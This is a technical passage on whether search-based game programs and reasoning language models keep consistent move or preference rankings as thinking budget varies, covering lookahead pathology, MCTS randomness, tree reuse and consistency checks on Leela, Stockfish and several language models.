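The D-chain is a worst case, so we can learn little from it about how UCT behaves in ordinary games. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) makes this point about Go, where UCT plays well with far fewer simulations than the worst-case results would require. But even one such case matters for the proposal about preferences, which is supposed to define what the agent prefers in every case.

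### When more search makes decisions worse

One might reply that the largest feasible budget is at least closer to the limit than a small one. This is often true, but researchers have known of exceptions since the 1980s. Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial board-splitting games in which deeper minimax searches led to worse decisions, an effect known as *lookahead pathology*. (Minimax is the usual name for the older, fixed-depth method.)

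A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that every position offers two moves, that a won position always has exactly one winning move, and that the evaluator misjudges each position with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others. In a lost position, both moves lose, but a search of one half-move calls the position won if either move looks like a winner, which happens 19 percent of the time. The same search misjudges a won position 9 percent of the time. After two half-moves, the search misjudges both kinds of position about 17 percent of the time, and after four, about 27 percent. The error rate rises even though the evaluator is equally accurate at every depth, because the search combines the evaluator's errors faster than it cancels them.

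Real games rarely behave like this, because neighbouring positions tend to have related values. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises 2010 work by Nau and colleagues, who found the effect strongest when a game has many moves per position, the values of neighbouring positions are weakly related, and the evaluator returns few distinct values. It was not widespread in real games, but it appeared in certain sub-games of chess and in variants of Kalah, a board game played with seeds and pits.

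Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT has the same problem. They generated artificial two-player games in which every position is a win for one side. When the player to move has a winning position, one move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. At a critical rate of 0 there are no bad moves, and at 1 every such position has only one good move. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games of 50 half-moves and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations. The evaluator's scores came from the distributions of scores that Stockfish, without searching, gives to won and lost chess positions.

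At a critical rate of 1, UCT's accuracy fell below its level at 10 simulations in every setting tested, regardless of the number of moves per position, the amount of exploration or the version of the evaluator. At 0.9, this drop appeared mainly with many moves per position and a lot of exploration. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

The cause lies partly in how UCT averages scores. Take a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1. The planner compares the winning move with the losing one by looking at what share of the later positions are won for its side:

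| Half-moves after the planner's move | Winning move | Losing move | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% | 3.1 |

The difference between the two moves halves with every half-move of depth. A planner that explores evenly gets most of its scores from the deepest positions it has reached, where the two moves look almost the same. Each time the number of positions doubles, averaging reduces the evaluator's random errors by a factor of only about 1.4, while the difference shrinks by a factor of 2. Eventually the errors are larger than the difference the planner needs to detect.

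Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that the effect can occur with a perfect evaluator if the exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a budget of N simulations. This is an extreme setting. For 100 simulations, c would have to be about 330, with scores between 0 and 1. In their experiments, they found pathology at much lower values of c.

Nguyen and Ramanujan compared the model with chess by measuring critical rates in several samples of about 20,000 chess positions each, using deep Stockfish searches in place of the true values. Around 40 to 50 percent of the positions had a critical rate above 0.9. Later in the game, most positions had a rate either above 0.9 or below 0.1. This makes the artificial games closer to chess than they first appear, but their critical rate is constant, while in chess it varies by position. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT shows the pathology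 in real games.

Their results are consistent with convergence. UCT can choose the right move with 100 simulations, the wrong one with 10,000, and the right one again in the limit. But an observer who sees only the choices at 100 and 10,000 simulations has no general reason to think the later one is closer to the choice in the limit. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting accuracy against budget before relying on UCT in a new application, which requires an independent way of knowing the right answers.

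### Can the limit serve as the agent's preferences?

The limiting ranking assigns one value to each move, so it is complete and transitive. It also doesn't depend on which other moves are available, though a ranking at a fixed budget can.

But when the search reaches the end of the game, the ranking of moves depends only on the rules and on how the agent ranks the final outcomes. AlphaZero and a program with a random evaluator would rank chess moves the same way in the limit, provided that both prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing and that both keep trying every move. Nothing AlphaZero learned in training would affect that ranking. The agent would contribute only its ranking of outcomes, which the programmer had to supply before the search could start.

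The limit of a fixed-depth search reflects more of the agent because it still depends on the evaluator. It also reflects the evaluator's mistakes, and each depth has a different limit. Choosing one of these limits as the agent's real ordering would need a reason other than convergence.

Preferences are also supposed to help explain what an agent does. In the D-chain, the limiting ranking puts continuing above stopping, but the agent stops at every budget it could ever have. One could say that it prefers to continue and always makes a mistake, but that preference does not help predict its choices. An observer would do better to describe the agent as wanting the highest reward and failing to find it.

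The limit is more useful as a standard for judging moves. If, in one of Leela's puzzles, the sacrifice Y wins by force and the quiet move X does not, then Y ranks above X in the limit. A program playing to win therefore makes a mistake by playing X, even if it would not find Y at any budget.

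## How do random sampling and reused search trees change the choice?

Even with a fixed budget, an agent can choose A in one run and B in the next. The planner may have drawn different random numbers, or it may have started with different results left over from earlier searches. In the notation c(O, b, r, h), the first is a change in r and the second is a change in h.

### Random playouts

Suppose a planner scores moves by random playouts, as the original MCTS does, and the player's true win rate in these playouts is 52 percent after move A and 54 percent after move B. If the planner runs n playouts for each move, the difference between the two observed win rates has a standard deviation of about 0.71/√n. With 100 playouts per move, that is 0.07, more than three times the true difference of 0.02.

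| Playouts per move | Chance that a run picks B | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.5% |

Disagreement falls quickly once the random error is smaller than the true difference. If the true difference were 0.01, the planner would need four times as many playouts to be equally reliable. These figures are only a rough guide to a real search, because MCTS doesn't divide its playouts evenly.

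In some problems, the best options are often this close. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware MCTS for Extremal Problems in Combinatorial Geometry*, used MCTS to place as many points as possible on a grid under rules such as "no three on a line", and found that the best and nearly best placements often differ very little in value. A small budget can have the same effect as a small difference in value. The video-game agents that Soemers and colleagues tested have 40 milliseconds per decision. In some games they complete fewer simulations than they have actions, so they behave almost randomly. In others, no simulation reaches a change in score, so every action ties.

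### Randomness that programmers add

A search with a fixed evaluator, such as AlphaZero's, returns the same move in every run if it uses one thread and adds no noise. During training, programmers add randomness because a program that always played the same games against itself would learn little.

The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) follows AlphaZero's design. In its training games, random probabilities replace a quarter of the prior at the root, which can decide the choice between two moves even when their scores contain no randomness. In the earlier example, where the prior gives A 0.9 but B scores 0.05 higher, the most-visited move changes from A to B at about 1,600 simulations without this noise. With the noise, the change comes anywhere between about 300 and 1,800 simulations, depending on how much of the random quarter goes to A. Every run plays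 A below that range and B above it. At 800 simulations, the program plays B if A gets less than 43 percent of the random quarter. With the distribution that Braun uses, this happens in about 47 percent of runs, so two runs disagree about half the time.

Programs in training also sample the move they play. A common rule gives each move a probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the *temperature*. In the noiseless version of the same example, A has 64 percent of the visits after 800 simulations. The program then plays A 64 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 76 percent at 0.5. In the limit of zero temperature, it always plays the most-visited move. More search makes runs disagree less often only by concentrating the visits. After 100,000 simulations, B has 93 percent of the visits, and two runs at a temperature of 1 still disagree 13 percent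 of the time.

For its matches against Stockfish, Braun switched off both the noise and the sampling. An observer who watched only the training games would therefore see many reversals that the finished player doesn't show.

### Parallel threads

Match play has its own source of randomness because many programs save time by running several simulations at once. Each new simulation has to start without the results of those still running. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe the usual remedies. In one, the planner temporarily records a loss (a *virtual loss*) for every move on a path it is still simulating, so that other workers try something else. In another, it adds unfinished simulations to the visit counts, which lowers the exploration bonuses of the moves being simulated.

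Both remedies spread the workers out, but the planner still chooses without the missing results. The order in which workers finish can affect which results are missing, and that order depends on the operating system and what else the computer is running. Running the program again with the same random seed may therefore produce a different tree and move, so r has to include thread timing as well as the seed. A budget in seconds makes this worse, because a busy computer completes fewer simulations. Braun counts search visits instead, partly so that background load cannot change the amount of search.

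Missing results do more harm when the search budget is small. Braun compared searches that ran one, four and sixteen simulations at a time. Running sixteen at a time means that up to 15 results can be missing at each step. With 1,000 simulations per move, this lowered the program's Elo rating by an estimated 45 points, which is within the margin of error. With only 100, it lowered the rating by about 235 points. A player rated 235 points below an opponent should score about 21 percent against it.

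Liu and colleagues studied how much more value a parallel search gives up across all its simulations than a sequential one. For trees of depth two, they proved that counting unfinished simulations limits this loss to the order of M/√(ln n), where M is the number of workers and n the number of simulations. The bound approaches zero very slowly, falling by only about 42 percent between 100 simulations and a million. Braun's figures suggest a faster improvement in practice, although both works measure how well the search performs, not how often two runs pick different moves.

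### Is it a noisy ordering or no ordering?

The definition, which a single reversal can violate, seems too strict for an agent that picks the better move 98 percent of the time. We could instead say that the agent has an ordering and sometimes makes a random mistake. Economists and psychologists have developed tests for the same problem in people, who often choose differently when asked the same question twice.

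Let p(X,Y) be the share of runs in which the agent picks X when it can choose only between X and Y. If the agent has a fixed ordering and random errors reverse each choice less than half the time, its choices satisfy *weak stochastic transitivity*:

if p(X,Y) ≥ ½ and p(Y,Z) ≥ ½, then p(X,Z) ≥ ½

When this holds for every set of three options, the agent has an ordering in a weaker sense. X ranks at least as high as Y if the agent picks X over Y in at least half of the runs.

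Random playouts can violate the condition. Suppose that a playout after each of three moves gives one of three results, all equally likely:

| Move | Possible results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2, 4.2, 9.2 | 5.2 |
| B | 1.1, 6.1, 8.1 | 5.1 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5.0 |

If the planner runs one playout per move and picks the higher result, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. Its majority choices form a cycle, even though the true averages are in the order A, B, C. With about 1,100 playouts per move, it picks A over C in about 98 percent of runs and the better move of each other pair in most runs, so the agent passes the test.

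The cycle at one playout doesn't show that the agent has cyclic preferences in any single run. If each run drew one result for every move, those results would rank all three, and the agent could choose from any pair by that ranking. Such an agent has a *mixture of orderings*, in which each run draws a complete ranking at random. Mixtures have to pass a different test:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

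No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Each ranking satisfies at most two of the three, so under any mixture of rankings the rates of these three choices sum to at most 2. In the example, the sum is 5/3, which a mixture can produce. If the agent made each of these choices in 90 percent of runs, the sum would be 2.7 and no mixture could explain it. With three options, some mixture fits the agent's choices whenever the sum is at most 2 for both this cycle and the reverse cycle.

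A search-based agent could fail even the second test, because the available options affect the search. A move paired with a weak rival gets most of the simulations, so the planner explores it more deeply than it would if the rival were strong, and may give it a different score. The agent then has no fixed ranking even within a run. A tester can check this by repeating the search with new seeds for each pair of moves. Separating 5/9 from 1/2 by two standard errors takes about 320 runs per pair, which is far easier with a program than with a person.

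### Results kept from earlier searches

After each move, a planner that reuses its search tree makes the current position the new root and keeps everything below it. Many programs multiply these old results by a decay factor, γ, to reduce their weight. *Real-Time Monte Carlo Tree Search in Ms Pac-Man* (Pepels, Winands and Lanctot, 2014) describes an early agent of this kind, which had 40 milliseconds per decision and faced ghosts whose behaviour it couldn't predict. If the program applies γ after every move, the reductions compound, so with γ = 0.6 a result from five moves ago counts for about 8 percent of a new one.

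Soemers and colleagues tested six values of the decay factor γ on 60 video games, playing at least 4,500 games with each value. Without tree reuse, their agent won 30.0 percent of its games, with a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. Values of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 (no decay) raised the win rate significantly, and the other three did not. Since both heavy decay and no decay helped, the experiment supports reusing the tree but gives little evidence about how much old results should count.

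Soemers's thesis on the same agents explains the reason for the decay more clearly. In a game with random events, an action can lead to several situations, and the old results average over all of them. Once the agent has acted, it knows which situation arose, and results from the others no longer apply. Suppose that action A is worth 0.8 in the situation that arose and 0.2 in an equally likely alternative, while B is worth 0.7 in both. The old search gave A an average of 0.5 over 100 visits. After another 100 visits at 0.8, A's combined average is 0.65, so the agent wrongly picks B. If the old results are weighted by γ = 0.4, A's average is 0.71, and the agent picks A.

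This reason for decay doesn't apply to deterministic games, and Soemers's agent sets γ to 1 when it detects that a game is deterministic. Zhang and colleagues also keep the whole subtree, since placing a point on a grid involves no chance. Across 20 random seeds, reuse made their program significantly faster on the larger grids without significantly reducing the number of points placed. Chess is deterministic too, but Braun's program keeps only 60 percent of the old visits so that old statistics don't dominate completely. One argument for this is that old scores tend to come from positions closer to the root, and the new search has since gone deeper.

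Inherited visits can also change how the new search explores. Zhang and colleagues reduce the exploration constant as visits accumulate, and they count inherited visits towards the total. If the budget is 1,000 and the new root inherits 400 visits, the search starts with 46 percent of the exploration constant it would have at the same position with no inherited visits.

### One position, two histories

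The effect on a choice is easiest to see with the new visits held fixed. Suppose that a fresh search of a position gives each of two moves 100 visits, with an average of 0.52 for A and 0.54 for B. The agent picks B if it compares averages. Now suppose that the game reached the same position by another route, on which an earlier search had already sent 150 simulations through A, with an average of 0.56, and none through B. If the agent keeps all of them, A's average is

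(100 × 0.52 + 150 × 0.56) / 250 = 0.544

and the agent picks A. The result for other ways of keeping the old visits is:

| Old visits kept | A's visits | A's average | Higher average | More visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.520 | B | Tie |
| One | 101 | 0.520 | B | A |
| 60 percent | 190 | 0.539 | B | A |
| All | 250 | 0.544 | A | A |

The second row follows a method from *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing* (Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer, 2020) that keeps a position's old average but resets its visit count to one. An agent choosing by average picks A only if it keeps more than two thirds of the old visits, while one choosing by visit count picks A if it keeps any.

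A real search would partly compensate for the old results, because A's inherited visits lower its exploration bonus and the planner would run more of the new simulations on B than on A. The table shows only the effect of the old results.

### Stored positions

Players often reach the same position by different orders of moves. Conventional chess engines therefore store positions they have searched in a *transposition table*, with a score, the depth of the search behind it and the best move found. They keep the table from one move to the next, and it can be large (Braun gave Stockfish a gigabyte for it).

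When the engine reaches a stored position again, it can use the stored score if the earlier search was at least as deep as the one it needs now. This usually saves time and improves the score, but it makes the result depend on what the engine searched before. Suppose a fresh search to a fixed depth scores move X at +0.3 pawns and Y at +0.1. If the table contains a deeper search that scored the position after X at −0.5, the engine picks Y at the same depth setting, because the effective depth is greater. The table also has limited space, so the entry may be gone if the engine has since searched many other positions.

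MCTS programs can share results in a similar way. In the program that Ariyurek and colleagues built, all the nodes for one game state point to the same table entry, so simulations that reach the state by one route change the averages on every other route. By contrast, storing only the output of a fixed evaluator saves time without changing the choice at a given number of simulations, because the evaluator would return the same number again.

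Sharing requires identical positions, which in chess means more than having the same pieces on the same squares. Castling rights, the chance to capture *en passant*, the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and earlier repetitions can all affect which moves are legal or when the game is drawn. Braun found that requiring an exact match ruled out most of the apparent matches. In self-play with an untrained network, sharing avoided only 0.02 percent of calls to the evaluator in searches of 1,000 simulations and 0.18 percent in searches of 10,000, and it made the program about 8 percent slower.

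### When should history matter?

If two routes lead to the same board but the position has already occurred twice on one of them, the agent may be right to choose differently there, because a third occurrence can bring a draw. This isn't a preference reversal, because the agent's options have changed.

Where the options are the same, old results can still be good evidence. If the scores in the example come from random playouts, the 150 old playouts measure the same thing as the 100 new ones, and ignoring them would waste information. The difference between their average of 0.56 and 0.52 could easily be due to chance. Keeping all the playouts puts A ahead, but only by 0.004, with a standard error of about 0.06. When the scores are this close, different search histories can easily lead to different choices even if the agent handles its evidence perfectly.

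But the agent has extra evidence about A and not B only because of what an earlier search happened to explore. That search probably favoured A because A's first scores were high, and some of those may have been lucky. Choosing the option with the most visits causes another problem. If the old visits had averaged 0.10 instead of 0.56, A's overall average would be 0.27, but A would still have 250 visits to B's 100, so the agent would choose A even though the old results were strong evidence against it. A planner that could redirect its new simulations would correct this only if it had enough of them.

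An observer can give both runs more search to test whether a difference between two histories comes from unequal evidence. In the example, suppose the new averages stay at 0.52 and 0.54. Then B has the higher average in both runs once each move has more than 150 new visits, even if the agent keeps every old result.

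## How much do choices change with thinking time in systems that have been measured?

Researchers have measured the effect of thinking time in two ways. The direct way is to give a program the same position with different budgets and count how often its choice changes. The other is to hold the budget fixed and check whether the program gives matching answers to questions that must have the same answer. Failing the second test shows that the program's estimates are inconsistent at that budget, but not that a longer search would change its choice.

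### New best moves at greater depths

The oldest measurements are of the first kind. In 1997, Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had Crafty search a large set of chess positions to a depth of 14 half-moves and recorded when its best move changed. Heinz repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought, in *Experimental Results* (1999). He removed duplicates from the set, which left 343 positions from real games, and compared the best move at each depth with those at all earlier depths. Both programs use iterative deepening, so a single search gives a best move for each of 14 budgets.

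At depths 11 to 14, each extra half-move still changed the best move in about 16 percent of positions on average. The rates were higher at small depths. *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* gives them for 130 positions from late middlegames and endgames:

| Depth (half-moves) | DarkThought changes its move | Crafty changes its move | DarkThought's changes that go to a move never best before |
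|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 45% | 100% |
| 4 | 29% | 27% | 58% |
| 6 | 27% | 24% | 63% |
| 8 | 22% | 21% | 36% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% | 48% |
| 12 | 16% | 12% | 43% |
| 14 | 13% | 14% | 41% |

Each row compares a depth with the previous one. Across all depths, DarkThought changed its move 368 times in these 130 positions, an average of 2.8 times per position. In 134 of the 368 cases, it went back to a move it had chosen at a smaller depth and then dropped. Crafty averaged 2.7 changes per position.

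We can't calculate from these rates how often the move at depth 14 differs from the move at depth 8, because some changes undo earlier ones and some positions produce far more changes than others. The rates do show that not every change is an improvement. If a program switches from X to Y and back to X, one of the two changes was for the worse, unless the moves are equally good.

Many of these changes may be between nearly equal moves. Heinz notes that when a program returns to its move from two or three depths earlier, there are typically several good moves with very similar scores. At depth 14, Crafty changed its move in 53 of 343 positions, or 15 percent, according to the combined counts in *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, *Experimental Results for the Middlegame Positions* and the table for the remaining positions. In 17 of the 53 cases, it returned to its move from depth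 12, which is the pattern that the odd-even effect produces. In 21 cases, it switched to a move that it had not preferred at any earlier depth. Near-ties are a less natural explanation for those 21, although the tables don't record how far apart the scores were.

It is also unclear whether the changes eventually stop as depth increases. DarkThought's rate fell to 13.7 percent at depth 14, and Heinz treats this as at most a hint of a further decline. With 343 positions, a rate of 16 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance. From depth 9 onwards, both programs changed their moves less often in the late middlegame and endgame positions than in the others. Heinz attributes almost all of this difference to the programs returning less often to the move they had chosen two depths earlier.

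Schröder (2002), in *The law of diminishing returns*, reported a much steeper decline for his program Rebel. Rebel kept a running count of how often each depth produced a new best move, and the rate was below 2 percent from depth 16 onwards. This may be consistent with Heinz's results. If the count came from ordinary play, where a clock limits each search, Rebel would have reached depth 16 mostly in positions that are quick to search, such as simple endgames, whereas Heinz searched every position to the same depth, however long it took. The same depth can also mean different amounts of search in different programs, because each has its own rules for skipping and extending lines.

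Guid and Bratko later ran the experiment on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, using Crafty, Rybka and Shredder. They found that the decline in new best moves depends on the values of the positions and the quality of the program's evaluator, among other factors. Chess programs therefore have no single rate of reversing their choices. A figure such as 16 percent describes two 1990s programs with hand-written evaluators on one set of positions.

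### Different scores for equivalent positions

The most detailed measurements for programs with a neural network and MCTS are of the second kind. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested a version of Leela from that year. Leela plays far better than any human, so a human can't reliably tell whether one of its scores is right. But the rules of chess guarantee that certain pairs of positions have the same value, so if Leela scores such a pair differently, at least one score must be wrong.

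Fluri and colleagues used four checks:

- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value of the position.
- Board symmetry: in a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters.
- Swapped colours: if White and Black exchange their pieces and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move faces the same task as before.
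- Recommended move: the value of a position is the value after the best move, so Leela's score should stay about the same after its own recommended move.

They ran Leela on one thread with 400 nodes per search, which removed nearly all the randomness described earlier. The symmetry check used 200,000 artificial positions with eight pieces each, and the other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. On Leela's scale from −1 to 1, a difference of 0.1 equals 5 percentage points of expected score, counting a draw as half a win.

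| Check | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large differences are rare, but they can matter in a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended the rook move Re8 for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent. After the move, its estimate fell to 0 percent, because Re8 allowed White to force checkmate.

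Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with seven different budgets. The share of positions in which the score moved by more than 0.1 was:

| Nodes per search | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% |
| 100 | 7.7% |
| 200 | 4.7% |
| 400 | 2.6% |
| 800 | 1.5% |
| 1,600 | 1.0% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% |

With one node there is no search, so the first row compares the evaluator's raw scores for two consecutive positions. From 100 nodes onwards, the share falls roughly in proportion to N^(−0.8), where N is the number of nodes. If that trend continued, cutting the share tenfold would take about 18 times as many nodes. Smaller differences disappear more slowly. The share of positions with a difference above 0.05 fell only from 19.5 to 6.5 percent as the budget rose from 400 to 3,200 nodes.

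Each row uses the same budget before and after the move, so the experiment measures inconsistency within each of seven budgets. But the recommended-move check also indirectly compares different budgets. A 400-node search uses only some of its nodes, say 250, on the move it recommends. The second search starts from the position after that move and uses all 400 there. Some of the differences probably arise because this longer search of the same position found something that the shorter one missed. The forced-move check has no such gap, since every simulation has to go through the only legal move. This may be one reason why Leela failed it less often.

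Fluri and colleagues compared scores, not choices, so none of these figures is a rate of reversals. Suppose Leela's chosen move scores 0.30 and the next-best move 0.25. If a further search lowers only the first score, by 0.1, Leela's choice changes. If the second move had scored 0.05, the same drop would not have changed the choice. The go-deep experiments count changed moves but don't record how much the scores differed.

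The symmetry check bears directly on whether Leela has a preference ordering at a given compute budget. A position and its rotated copy are equivalent, so an agent that ranks positions by their real prospects should be indifferent between them. In some cases, Leela would clearly prefer one to the other only because of how the board is turned.

An average failure rate from random testing is also a poor guide to an agent's behaviour when someone else chooses the positions, because a determined tester can find large discrepancies more often. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest discrepancies, combines and slightly alters them, and tests the results. At 1,600 nodes, score differences above 0.5 occurred in 0.05 percent of cases in a random sample of positions, and in 0.2 to 0.5 percent of cases in three runs of the genetic algorithm. The algorithm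 did not find small differences more often. Both methods found differences above 0.1 in just under 4 percent of cases, and the random sample had more differences above 0.05.

### Is it the evaluator or the amount of search?

The same checks on Stockfish help separate the effect of the evaluator from that of the search. Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish with its neural network evaluator and with an older evaluator that experts wrote by hand. They adjusted each version's budget until it scored about half the points in a match against Leela searching 400 nodes. The neural version needed about 81,000 nodes, and the handwritten version about 4.1 million.

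The handwritten version was more consistent on most of the checks, although the two were about equally strong. Its score moved by more than 0.1 after its recommended move in 8.5 percent of positions, against 15.8 percent for the neural version. This could mean that the handwritten evaluator is more consistent, or that the extra search made up for its faults. To find out, Fluri and colleagues gave the handwritten version only 81,000 nodes:

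| Check (difference above 0.1) | Neural evaluator, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten, 4.1 million nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 15.8% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Swapped colours | 15.3% | 14.8% | 7.9% |
| Forced move | 7.3% | 15.4% | 8.1% |
| Board symmetry | 5.6% | 19.2% | 2.5% |

With equal budgets, the handwritten version lost most of its advantage, and it did much worse on forced moves and board symmetry. Fluri and colleagues call this slight evidence that consistency depends more on the amount of search than on the quality of the evaluator. On the recommended-move check, though, 50 times as much search removed only about a third of the failures.

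Stockfish's failure rates are not comparable with Leela's. Leela gives a score of 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish does so whenever it estimates that a win or loss is sufficiently likely. This inflates the differences between Stockfish's scores. The match results also show that two programs can score equally well against the same opponent and still fail these checks at different rates, so playing strength can't be used as a measure of consistency.

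### Language models with thinking budgets

Chess moves have correct answers, at least in principle, so some of these reversals are corrections. Researchers can also vary the budget of language models on choices that depend more on judgement or taste. A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes intermediate text before it answers, and users can often limit the length of this text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Such a model normally builds no search tree and has no separate evaluator, so the results for chess programs may not apply to it.

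In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether more reasoning makes language models less prone to six well-known human biases. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Another is framing, in which people choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. The study used five short management scenarios for each bias, 30 in total. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with the biasing feature, and the model answered on a 7- or 11-point scale.

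Kraishan scored the bias as

s = k · (average answer with the feature − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If an irrelevant number moves the average answer from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-point scale, s is 0.16. The size of s, ignoring its sign, shows how much the feature affects the model's answers in either direction.

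The experiment covered seven models from four families and took 12,350 calls, with ten repetitions of each combination. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, but these limits had little to do with how much the models wrote:

| Model | Average tokens at a limit of 0 | At 1,024 | At 4,096 | At 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
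| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |

Claude stayed within the limits but used far less than the larger ones allowed. The service that relayed the requests converted GPT-5.1's three positive limits into effort levels, which produced almost the same amount of text. The other two models kept reasoning even at a limit of 0, and 79 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers exceeded the limit of 1,024. An experimenter who recorded only the requested limits would have wrongly reported a fourfold or eightfold increase in thinking.

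Kraishan therefore compared bias with the tokens each model actually used. The size of the bias didn't reliably fall for any of the four reasoning models. For Claude, it rose by an estimated 0.003 per doubling of tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. The range from no reasoning to 620 tokens spans about nine doublings, so the estimated total change is less than 0.03. GPT-5.1's bias rose by 0.008 per doubling, which was significant in one of two statistical tests. That result is effectively a comparison between no reasoning and a little over 100 tokens.

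Comparing the reasoning models with matched versions that answer directly gave a similar result. The reasoning models' bias was 0.031 larger on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The bias was usually between a quarter and a third of the scale, so reasoning seems unlikely to reduce it much in these scenarios. For DeepSeek and Qwen, though, the direct-answer version is a different model with different weights, so a difference between the two doesn't show that one agent's preferences reverse between budgets.

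Of the six biases measured, only anchoring shifted answers in the human direction, with an average score of 0.163. Framing shifted them the opposite way by 0.336, a third of the scale. The other four biases also had negative averages, but with five scenarios each, none was statistically reliable.

This experiment varies the budget and measures how much a model's answers to two wordings differ at each budget. Suppose that on an 11-point scale a model picks option 4 for the neutral wording and 6 for the biased one when it answers directly, and 7 and 9 after long reasoning. Its bias score is 0.2 both times, although both answers have moved by three points. The bias score can therefore stay flat whether many choices change or none do. Kraishan has released the scored data, so others could compare the neutral answers across budgets, which would be closer to a test for reversals.

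*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 47 trick questions with correct answers, at four levels of reasoning. The model was right 73.2 percent of the time with about 128 reasoning tokens and 65.3 percent with about 512. This drop is weak evidence that language models have a version of lookahead pathology. With three runs per question, there were at most 141 answers at each level, and the difference is less than one and a half standard errors. Also, only 574 of 1,368 calls across all the models and conditions gave a valid response, so the two percentages may not describe the same questions.

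### Written reasoning and attitudes to risk

The most direct evidence on preferences comes from choices between investments. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. In the main experiment, the models had to answer with a single token, A or B, without any written reasoning.

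At this one budget, the models came close to having an ordering. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair of portfolios in both orders, averaged out the effect of position, and looked for cycles among triples. Depending on the model, 85.7 to 100 percent of triples had no cycle. No model preferred a portfolio that had both a lower return and a higher risk. But adding a third, clearly worse portfolio often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Similarly, a chess program's preference between two moves can depend on which other moves it has to search.

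The order of the options also affected choices. In seven models with openly available weights, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. When higher returns came with higher risk, the models picked the same slot in both orders in 14 percent of pairs, and this rose to 42 percent when the model valued the two portfolios about equally. Changing the order can therefore reverse a choice between different portfolios, even at a fixed budget. These results appear in an appendix, while the main text plays down the effect on the grounds that position decides the choice only when the two portfolios are identical.

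Buchanan and Foster then let four small models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, explain their reasoning before choosing. They described the choices with a simple model:

log-odds of picking the first portfolio = α + κ · (V₁ − V₂), with V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here μ is a portfolio's expected return in percent and σ its standard deviation. β measures aversion to risk, κ how strongly differences in value affect the choice, and α the advantage of being listed first. If the two portfolios are equally good, only α matters, so it can be converted into the chance of picking the first one:

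| Model | Picks the first of two equal portfolios: no reasoning | With reasoning | Risk aversion β: no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 54% | 93% | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 59% | 82% | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 67% | 89% | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 58% | 24% | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

Reasoning made position more important in all four models, and in Qwen3 it moved the advantage to the second slot. More decisive choices overall would not fully explain this, because α grew proportionally more than κ, which also rose in all four models. Dividing α by κ gives roughly the extra percentage points of return that would offset the advantage. By this measure, being listed first was worth about 4.5 points for Llama without reasoning and 14.4 with it. For Ministral, the figure rose from 3.9 to 6.4.

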